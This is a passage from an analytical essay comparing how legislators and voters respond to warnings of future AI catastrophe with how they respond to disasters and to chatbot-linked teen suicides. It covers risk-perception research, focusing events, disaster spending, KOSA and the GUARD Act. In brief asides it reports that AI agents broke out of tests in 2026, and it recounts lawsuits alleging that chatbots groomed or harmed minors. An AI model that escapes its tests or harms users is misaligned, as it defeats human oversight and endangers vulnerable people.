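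*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) then reanalysed the 1978 data together with the only two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both judgements and media coverage for the same causes of death. Pachur sorted the causes into dramatic, such as tornadoes and homicide, and undramatic, such as asthma and stroke. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated them, relative to undramatic ones, only in the American data. When he combined the three studies, the results were about seven times as likely if no such bias existed as if it did. The number of deaths people could recall in their own circle reliably predicted their judgements in all three studies.

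This does not show that the media have no influence. The German and Swiss samples were small (45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, which could hide errors in the size of their estimates. Personal cases are also not the only rival explanation. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) describe earlier work in which people's beliefs depended strongly on the years of life lost to a cause of death and on how much it threatens their own age group. Students may overestimate road deaths partly because people their age die on the roads.

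If Pachur is right, people should perceive the risks of platform harms and AI catastrophe very differently, and newspapers can do little about it. Many parents know a teenager who has been miserable because of something on a phone, so they can think of an example when a senator reads out a percentage from Facebook's research. Nobody has a relative who died in an AI catastrophe. This conclusion goes well beyond the studies, though, because they asked about the frequency of familiar causes of death, not the chance of something new.

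### Availability cascades

People also learn about risks from each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can spread through a society because people keep hearing it, until legislators feel they have to act. The process has four parts:

1. A striking event draws attention to a danger, often with help from activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs".
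2. People who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence. Each person who repeats the claim makes it more familiar and more believable to the next. This is an informational cascade.
3. Doubters keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because they don't want to seem callous. This is a reputational cascade, and it removes contrary evidence from public discussion.
4. Politicians face a public that seems unanimous, and pass a law.

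Their main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in a disused canal, then sold the site to the school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were built around it. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in early 1978 that these levels were not threatening, but the local newspaper kept covering residents' fears.

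Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, read the stories that June and began taking a petition door to door. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and urged pregnant women and children under two to leave, and the other residents asked why they should stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense. By then, according to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned the danger risked being called an accessory to a cover-up. In 1980 the *New York Times* put on its front page a study of residents' damaged chromosomes that other scientists had not yet reviewed and later discredited. Polls that year found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up such sites.

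Later studies by the state and by national health bodies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the country spent billions on a risk that nobody had shown to be significant. They want more peer review and cost-benefit analysis in government, and better protection of officials from sudden public pressure.

True beliefs can spread in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein accept this, and say that such campaigns often do good by alerting the public to neglected problems. Their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. Someone who believes that cigarettes cause cancer because everyone else does is taking part in an informational cascade and is also right. So the spread of alarm by repetition and social pressure is no evidence that the danger was small, and judging its size requires looking at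 the danger itself.

Even Love Canal is an ambiguous case. The EPA had been drafting a law on contaminated sites before the 1978 publicity, so the cascade helped pass a law that officials already thought necessary. The case for cleaning up thousands of other dumps did not depend entirely on whether Love Canal had made anyone ill.

The campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act followed a similar pattern. Haugen's leak was the striking event, reporters and senators repeated the figures, and bereaved parents kept the issue in the news, as Gibbs had. Kuran and Sunstein's term for activists, "availability entrepreneurs", fits these parents without implying bad faith, since Kuran and Sunstein allow that such people may have entirely unselfish motives. Social pressure is harder to establish. Three senators voted against the Senate's package in 2024, and Rand Paul publicly blocked the bill in 2026,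 so open opposition was at least possible. But some of the 91 senators who voted for the package may have had private doubts about its effect on speech.

The right-to-warn letter met some of the conditions for a cascade. Well-known scientists endorsed it, which should impress people who know little about AI. But it lacked a striking event, which Kuran and Sunstein think generally starts the process. On their account, a warning about AI should spread much further once something has visibly gone wrong, even if the insiders' evidence is no better. The warnings of 2026 came after AI agents had broken out of tests.

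### A danger with no past example

Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so availability has to depend on how easily people can imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman also conjectured that when people can't think of any reasonable story that leads to an event, they treat it as impossible or very unlikely. If so, people's estimates of the likelihood of AI catastrophe should depend heavily on whether they can picture how it would happen, and only slightly on the credentials of the person giving the warning.

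Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, adds that people often pay little attention to a harm's probability. They may worry far too much about it or ignore a real danger. When William Saunders told senators in 2024 that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophic within about three years, the number may therefore have mattered less than it should. Some listeners would have treated it as zero, and others would have been just as frightened by 1 per cent.

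Fiction is the most plentiful source of stories, but a vivid story can make others harder to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman thought that once people settle on one account of how something might happen, they struggle to think of others, and that they prefer simple accounts in which few things change. A film about a rebellious robot may therefore do little to support a warning that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. Viewers also know that films are invented. If people disregard newspapers when they judge causes of death, as Pachur's results suggest, they may well disregard films too.

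*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, suggests that doing so may make imagined future systems intuitively vivid. It adds that researchers have not yet established whether anthropomorphism itself affects what people fear.

Analogies use people's memory of real events, as when Senator Blumenthal presented AI as a repeat of social media. But they also steer people's attention towards harms like the ones they remember.

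A near miss is an actual event with few victims. In principle it should be the most persuasive of the three, since it shows that part of the story can really happen. The agent incidents of 2026 were near misses. But experience can also limit what people expect. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated recent floods as an upper bound on the losses they needed to worry about. Similarly, an AI incident that ends with a company apologising and tightening its security may convince people both that incidents happen and that they end that way.

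### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Some critics of AI insiders think that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets this out as a formal argument and questions its steps. For instance, some critics say that warnings of extinction have fed hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more warnings. Even if the warnings did feed the hype, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms.

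It does accept that a warning can distract from current harms when it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and openly plays down those harms. The right-to-warn letter doesn't fit that description well, since the signatories listed inequality and misinformation alongside extinction. OpenAI's exit agreements also stopped former employees from criticising the company over harms of any kind.

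The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than catastrophic ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which one worry displaces another.

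The experiments support part of the common explanation, since people did worry more about harms they could already see, as availability predicts. But this need not be an error of judgement, because someone can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is certain, than about extinction, which is not. A few headlines also raised concern about an event that has never happened, so warnings can affect people even without past examples. A single survey measurement can't show how long that concern lasts.

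Critics are also concerned with more than what individuals worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of sight. Even if a person can worry about two things at once, a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not study committees, funders or regulators. The Senate hearing of September 2024 is one small piece of evidence, and it suggests the reverse of what the critics fear, because the senators spent much of their time on present harms even though Saunders warned of catastrophe.

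### Likely, worrying and urgent

Believing that a danger is likely is different from wanting politicians to deal with it first. Almost everyone knows that thousands of people will die on the roads next year, yet few voters choose a candidate based on road safety. Conversely, the EPA found in 1987 that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above water pollution and ozone depletion. That ranking measured what people thought important, and they could have given it without believing that waste sites killed the most people.

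Pachur says his findings do not contradict evidence that the press influences which issues the public thinks important, or how concerned people are. Heavy coverage of Instagram could therefore have moved children's safety up the political agenda even if it did not change parents' estimates of the danger. The usual account would then be right about the effect of publicity but wrong about the reason, because publicity would raise an issue's priority rather than the perceived probability of harm.

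Surveys about AI can go wrong in the same way. A respondent might think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, say she is very worried about it, and still want Congress to deal with prices first. These answers are consistent, but a headline based on only one of them would mislead. The form of the question matters too. If people are asked how worried they are about each risk separately, concern about one can rise without concern about another falling, as in Hoes and Gilardi's results. But if they have to choose the most important risk, more people choosing one means fewer choosing the others, so such a poll will seem to confirm the distraction argument whenever concern about catastrophe grows.

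To find out whether the events of summer 2026 changed opinion, a pollster would have to ask similar samples an identically worded question before and after. Even then, the pollster could not attribute a change to any one cause, because the incidents, the coverage and the AI companies' own calls for caution came so close together. For a legislator, the most useful question would be about priorities, because a senator has little reason to spend floor time on a bill if voters worry about AI but still put every other issue first.

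## How legislatures and voters respond to disasters and to warnings

Responses to floods, earthquakes and oil spills are better evidence of how voters and legislators act than polls about people's priorities, because governments have to choose every year how much to spend before a disaster and how much after it. Research on those choices is closer than the psychology experiments to the decision Congress faces over AI, although it deals with dangers that have struck many times before.

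### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden, visible and usually harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. He thought that statistics were often not enough to get politicians' attention, and that a problem usually needs a push from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a politician's own experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. His 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, mainly to one place or group of people, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which of them will change anything.

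An accident that hurts nobody still meets the definition if it shows what could happen next time, but a forecast without an event does not. Haugen's leak fits fairly well, since it came suddenly and concerned a particular group, and most senators learned of it from the same newspaper as everyone else. The right-to-warn letter was also sudden, but it mostly listed risks that governments and AI companies had already acknowledged.

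Birkland, in *After Disaster*, applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He expected an event to move an issue further up the agenda if it received more news coverage, did more damage, affected more people and brought more groups forward to talk about it. What those groups said about existing policy also mattered. To see what Congress was discussing, he looked at witness testimony at its hearings.

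The oil spills show that a disaster can lead to a law even when no person has died. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the oil killed huge numbers of seabirds. Outrage at the damage ended what Birkland describes as a 14-year logjam, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. As with Haugen's leak, the public had a company to blame. The evidence from nuclear accidents is less clear. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no identifiable injuries, and most of the changes came from the nuclear regulator rather than a major new statute.

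Some harms develop too slowly to count as events. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues counted mentions of COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic strongly affected both, but in their view it was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected it and it was not confined to one area. They also saw little sign that governments had learned how to handle the next one. They warn against treating new statutes as proof of learning, since many only add money to existing programmes. Teenagers' worsening mental health is also a slow harm, which may be why a sudden leak about it made such a difference.

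### Why earthquakes changed more law than hurricanes

*The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture by Birkland (2005), lists the laws that followed American earthquakes. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked schools just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. Within a month, California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to state laws on hospitals and on building near faults. In 1986, California passed two laws after an earthquake in Mexico City, acting on deaths in another country.

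He could find only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state law, Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and the state changed its rules. The United States started a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but had no equivalent for wind until 2004. At congressional hearings, witnesses who were discussing earthquakes, but not a particular one, talked mostly about the national programme, while witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mostly about relief.

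Experts are a large part of Birkland's explanation. Seismologists and engineers had been organised for decades and could offer technical remedies. The remedies for hurricanes tended to be unpopular limits on where people could build, and fewer specialists were asking for them. Earthquakes are also more frightening because nobody can predict them, whereas people get some warning of a hurricane and can leave. He calls disaster policy a "policy without publics" because it depends on experts to advance it.

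Matching laws to events after the fact can mislead, though, because California has so many earthquakes that almost any earthquake law will come soon after one. Birkland's list also credits the 1971 earthquake with a bridge-strengthening programme that appears among the laws of 1986. The national act of 1977 could equally be the work of advocates such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. But Birkland also credits earlier earthquakes in Alaska and China, so the act isn't a clear example of a warning producing a law by itself.

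On this account, the AI insiders of 2024 had something like the engineers' advantage, since they belonged to a professional community with proposals to make. But they lacked a series of events like the one that had kept legislators' attention on earthquakes.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters give politicians a reason to act before a disaster. They collected results from about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with data on federal spending and disaster damage in the three years before each election. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

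Relief grew enormously over the period. In the table, the amounts are dollars per person over three years, adjusted for inflation.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 |

Even the small rise in preparedness spending in 2004 came from grants to fire departments, most of them related to terrorism. Without those grants, the figure was 53 cents.

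Healy and Malhotra compared each county's voting results across elections, after removing nationwide effects in each election year. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. They estimated that the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

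They then estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1 per cent increase in this spending was associated with a fall of about 0.105 per cent in later damage. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before an election, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending would avoid $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Including the savings over all later cycles, discounted for interest and depreciation, raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

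Other writers often repeat the $15 figure as if it were precise. The underlying estimate for a single cycle has a margin of error from less than $2 to about $13 saved per dollar spent on preparedness. The $15 is also an average, and the next project would probably save less than the best ones already built. But preparedness would be a good investment even if the true figure were a third as large.

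A president who responds to these incentives will spend too little before disasters and a good deal after them. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one more dollar of preparedness spending per person would have cost about $291 million and produced a net benefit of about $4 billion. Relief also seems to have followed political support, since counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more of it, even after accounting for damage. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

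In these findings, voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. That looks more like gratitude from people who received a cheque than sympathy for people who lost their homes, although the findings are usually taken to show that voters care about victims they can see and ignore those they can't. The method would also have missed much of any national sympathy. If voters in Ohio had rewarded a president for helping Florida, the adjustment for each year would have removed much of the effect.

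Healy and Malhotra also tested three explanations for why voters did not reward presidents for the projects. Projects that took longer than one term did not explain it, because those that began and ended within a term earned no reward either. The size of the projects made no difference. Voters also did not respond more to money spent just before the election, so they were not short-sighted in that sense. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not rule out that most voters had never heard of the projects.

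A very large disaster can change this for a while. In January 2005 experts described the weak levees in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but the state did little on a large scale until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. In New Orleans the concern soon faded. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of residents named levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters ranked flood protection first. The questions differed, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

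### Whether voters oppose prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said the government should put preventing disasters first, and 20 per cent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

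They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had refused to do so. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief.

Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues looked at votes on real measures. They found 11 referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections and that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the preparedness measures slightly below that average. Some of the votes came soon after a disaster, as the Californian one did, so the results don't show that voters will pay for prevention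 when there hasn't been a recent disaster.

In an earlier survey, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the typical respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain opposition to preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues treat the same answers as support for it. Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparing for the next one. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that opposition seemed to come from a lack of information or from misconceptions about the advantages of preparing.

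The county data and the surveys can be consistent. Survey respondents read what the governor had done, while voters in a real election probably saw television pictures of relief and heard nothing about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. But even if voters value prevention, they can't reward it when they haven't heard about it, so politicians still have an incentive to favor relief.

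This makes it harder to blame the public for the weak response to AI insiders' warnings. Voters who have read about the dangers may well want Congress to prevent them. Insiders can inform voters about the dangers, but they cannot later show them the catastrophe that a law averted. It is also easier to win public support for flood control than for AI safeguards, because people who support flood control have seen floods.

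### Laws named after victims

Legislators sometimes name bills after identified victims, and California's Adam's Law extended the practice to chatbots. Researchers, including Reed and colleagues, have studied how a victim's story changes support for a bill, but there seems to be no reliable count of how often bills named after victims pass compared with others. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because people remember the laws that passed and sponsors may choose a child's name for a bill that already has good prospects.

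Legislatures respond to the deaths of individual victims at very different speeds. A neighbour killed seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey in July 1994, and about three months later the state enacted Megan's Law, under which authorities tell communities about sex offenders living nearby. A federal version followed in 1996. Congress passed a law on missing children the year after Adam Walsh was murdered, but it did not pass the much broader sex offender law named after him until 2006, 25 years after his death.

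Critics say that legislators write these laws around an unusual case. Megan's parents did not know that their neighbour had earlier convictions, and a public register might have told them. But in most cases of child sexual abuse the abuser is a relative or someone else the family trusts, and many abusers have no record. In 2008 researchers at New Jersey's corrections department reported finding no sign that Megan's Law had reduced sexual reoffending. An identified victim may therefore help a bill to pass but also make it a worse law.

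### Ozone and a warning that worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. They expected the damage to grow over decades. Although nobody could identify a person whose skin cancer was caused by CFCs, Congress gave regulators power to protect the ozone layer in 1977, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols the following year.

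The American aerosol ban is better evidence than the Montreal Protocol that a warning alone can produce law, because the ban came seven years before anyone reported the "ozone hole", a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. British scientists reported the hole in 1985, and two dozen countries signed the protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut production of the main CFCs. The hole was a striking event, although scientists were still arguing about its cause when the protocol was signed and it had no known human victims.

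The ozone warning was easier to act on than the AI warnings. It named particular chemicals and a mechanism that other scientists could check. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could hope to sell substitutes. Aerosols already had cheap alternatives, and the public understood skin cancer. The AI insiders of 2024 warned of several different dangers from a general technology, and no AI company had a safer substitute ready to sell.

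### Sandy Hook and victims without a federal law

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The public knew the victims' names and faces, and some of their parents travelled to Washington to lobby senators. Four months later a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, a month after another gunman killed 19 children at a school in Texas, and that law made only modest changes.

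DeLeo and colleagues use school shootings as an example of events that attract attention but don't often change policy. Where people already disagree strongly, they say, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's. Gun control had well-organised opponents, divided the parties and involved a disputed constitutional right. Yet New York and Connecticut passed stricter gun laws within four months of the Sandy Hook shooting, while Congress did not. Sympathy for the children can't explain that difference, but the voting rules and the balance of parties probably can.

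KOSA shares some features with gun control, including a constitutional objection and a majority that did not lead to a law, but it has much more bipartisan support than gun control had.

### Thirty whistleblowers

A direct test of the common explanation would compare many insiders, some who reported past harm and some who warned of future harm. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, assembled the closest thing to such a sample. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields, including what the person reported, why, to whom and what they lost by doing so.

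Their paper classifies the wrongdoing by type, with fraud accounting for 23 per cent of cases and safety violations for 20 per cent. In 80 per cent of cases, the wrongdoing was still going on. The classification doesn't separate past harm from possible future harm, and ongoing wrongdoing could involve either. For example, a company that falsifies safety tests is breaking the rules even if nobody has been hurt yet.

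Beri and Baker's sample can't show which disclosures succeed because, as they acknowledge, it includes only successful ones. One of their cases seems doubtful as a success. David Lochridge, who worked for the submersible company OceanGate, raised concerns in 2018 about the safety of its vessel. He lost his job, and the company kept diving until the vessel imploded in 2023, killing five people. His warning is one of the closest parallels to an AI insider's because it concerned a specific danger with no identified victim.

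Because the dataset is public, a researcher could sort its 30 cases by whether the harm had already happened. To compare outcomes, the researcher would also need disclosures that had no effect, and few of those become public.

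## Deaths linked to chatbots as a comparison within AI

The AI industry offers a better comparison than a list of successful whistleblowers. From October 2024, families sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots, while insiders were still trying to interest Congress in future dangers. The lawsuits and the warnings concerned much the same technology, and OpenAI faced both. Several politicians also dealt with both, including Senators Hawley and Blumenthal and Governor Newsom of California. This comparison therefore largely avoids the differences between an old industry and a new one that confuse any comparison with Facebook.

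Unlike the insiders, the families could name a person who had died. But the deaths had already happened, while the insiders were warning about future harm, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of having an identified victim from the effect of timing.

### The families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to artificial characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that his parents alleged the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The family settled in January 2026, so no court has ruled on what caused his death.

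Adam Raine, from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, they allege that his long conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending in September 2026.

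Neither was the first death of this kind. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported a widow's account that her husband had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. She did not want the family named. American legislators took little notice. A death can also stay private for a long time, as Juliana Montoya's did. She died by suicide in Colorado in November 2023, aged 13, and her family learned what Character.AI's chatbots had written to her only after the police examined her phone. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, believes that sexual conversations with one chatbot left Juliana ashamed and badly damaged her mental health. Character.AI also settled with the Montoya family.

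By September 2026 NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. Many, but not all, involve children. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025, is suing Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

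On 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raine family sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) identifies the emotional manipulation of minors as a particular concern of the inquiry. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

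On 16 September Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. A third parent, from Texas, testified alongside them without giving her name. Her son was alive and the public could not identify him, while the names of the other two parents' children were already well known.

In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, with Blumenthal as his main Democratic partner. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify their users' ages and disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexual conduct with them or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)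 that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. Medill (2026) reports that Hawley shared the families' testimonials before telling the room, "This has got to stop." Blumenthal's office quotes him thanking the parents for their bravery.

The House took a milder approach. The KIDS Act, which it passed on 29 June 2026, contains a section on chatbots called the SAFE BOTs Act. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, lists what it would require of companies whose chatbots talk to minors:

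- disclose at the start of a session, and whenever a user asks, that the chatbot is not a person;
- prevent it from claiming to be a licensed professional;
- provide the details of suicide and crisis hotlines;
- advise a user to take a break after three hours;
- adopt policies to address threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and gambling and drugs.

The last item omits suicide and self-harm, although most of the parents had come to Washington about them. The House bill would have offered a teenager in Sewell Setzer's position a hotline number and a suggestion to stop for a while, whereas the GUARD Act would have barred him from the service. SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reports that Blumenthal called the House package "dead in the Senate".

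Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced another bill in June 2026, and Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced one in July. In August the Commerce Committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of which covered chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Constantin (2026) expected almost none of that summer's AI bills to pass, in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*. In September NPR found that there was still no federal law governing AI companies. The chatbot bills face the same January deadline as KOSA.

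The GUARD Act faces the same kind of criticism as KOSA. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. An age check on every chatbot would also affect every adult who uses one. No senator on the committee voted against the bill, but it is easy to vote for such a bill in front of bereaved parents.

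### State laws

New York acted first. Its May 2025 budget required companies to tell users of AI companions at the start of an interaction and every three hours that they were not talking to a human. Companies also needed a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law took effect that November.

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, has similar requirements, with extra protection for users whom a company knows to be minors. It also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 a violation. Garcia had campaigned for the law. On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He thought it might amount to a ban on minors using the technology.

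A year later he signed a stronger measure, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* explains that companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they admit children, they must assess the risks, set protective defaults and offer parental controls. They may not sell children's personal information, and independent auditors will check their safety measures. An intentional violation can cost $15,000 for each affected child. New York followed with its second law on 28 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that it prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors, such as claiming a personal relationship with the user or encouraging secrecy.

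Both states therefore began with warnings and crisis protocols for all users and returned within about 18 months to restrict what companies may offer children. The states acted quickly, but the families did not control what the laws contained. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, and people NPR interviewed found similar wording in at least ten states. Many of the bills followed SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

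A sponsor of a Colorado chatbot bill told Cynthia Montoya that she would have a say in it, but she heard nothing for weeks, and the bill appeared without her input. A person with knowledge of the drafting told NPR that Google had worked on it with a Colorado health nonprofit. The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those within search engines and those for developers, and critics think ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, one of the sponsors, defended the exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses. Montoya's main objection was that the bill imposed no duty of care, the same complaint that Tammy Rodriguez and other parents made about the House version of KOSA.

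In Colorado, an identified victim helped create demand for a law, but lobbyists still had a great deal of influence over its text. Legislators had a strong reason to pass something called a chatbot safety bill but much less reason to read its exemptions closely.

### How the speeds compare

A reasonable starting point for timing the political response to chatbot deaths is Garcia's lawsuit of 22 October 2024, the first such case to attract wide attention in the United States. For the insiders' warnings, the starting point is the right-to-warn letter of 4 June 2024, which was followed by Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

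| Step | Chatbot deaths | Right-to-warn letter |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing with those concerned | Nearly 11 months | 15 weeks |
| Main federal bill introduced | 12 months | Just over 11 months |
| First state law | Under 7 months (New York) or 12 months (SB 243) | Just under 16 months (SB 53) |
| Senate committee approves a bill | 18 months | Not within two years |
| Either chamber passes a bill | 20 months (House) | Not within two years |

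The insiders got a hearing much sooner than the families did, mostly because Blumenthal's subcommittee was already working on AI. A federal bill took about as long in each case. The families did better later, when a committee or a whole chamber had to vote. The two cases differ mainly in these votes, although sympathy might seem likelier to produce hearings than votes.

These timings are rough. If the count for chatbot deaths started with the Belgian report of 2023, New York would have taken more than two years to pass a law, and the response to the insiders would look quicker at almost every stage. SB 53 also owed little to the insiders' letter, and New York's first law may have owed little to Garcia.

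California allows a closer comparison because the same governor dealt with both kinds of bill in the same session. Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks that have no identified victim, two weeks before he signed SB 243, on chatbots. He had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, and he vetoed the stricter chatbot bill in 2025. In each case he signed another measure about a year after the veto. If identified victims made the main difference, it is odd that he treated the two kinds of bill so similarly. The two kinds of bill fared most differently in Congress.

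The timing of the chatbot legislation is some evidence for the common explanation. Companion chatbots had been on sale for several years before Garcia sued, and American legislators had shown little interest in them. Within a year of her lawsuit, two large states had laws on them and several bills were before Congress. But millions more people, many of them teenagers, started using chatbots over the same period, and legislators would probably have taken up the subject eventually without any lawsuit.

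### What else differed

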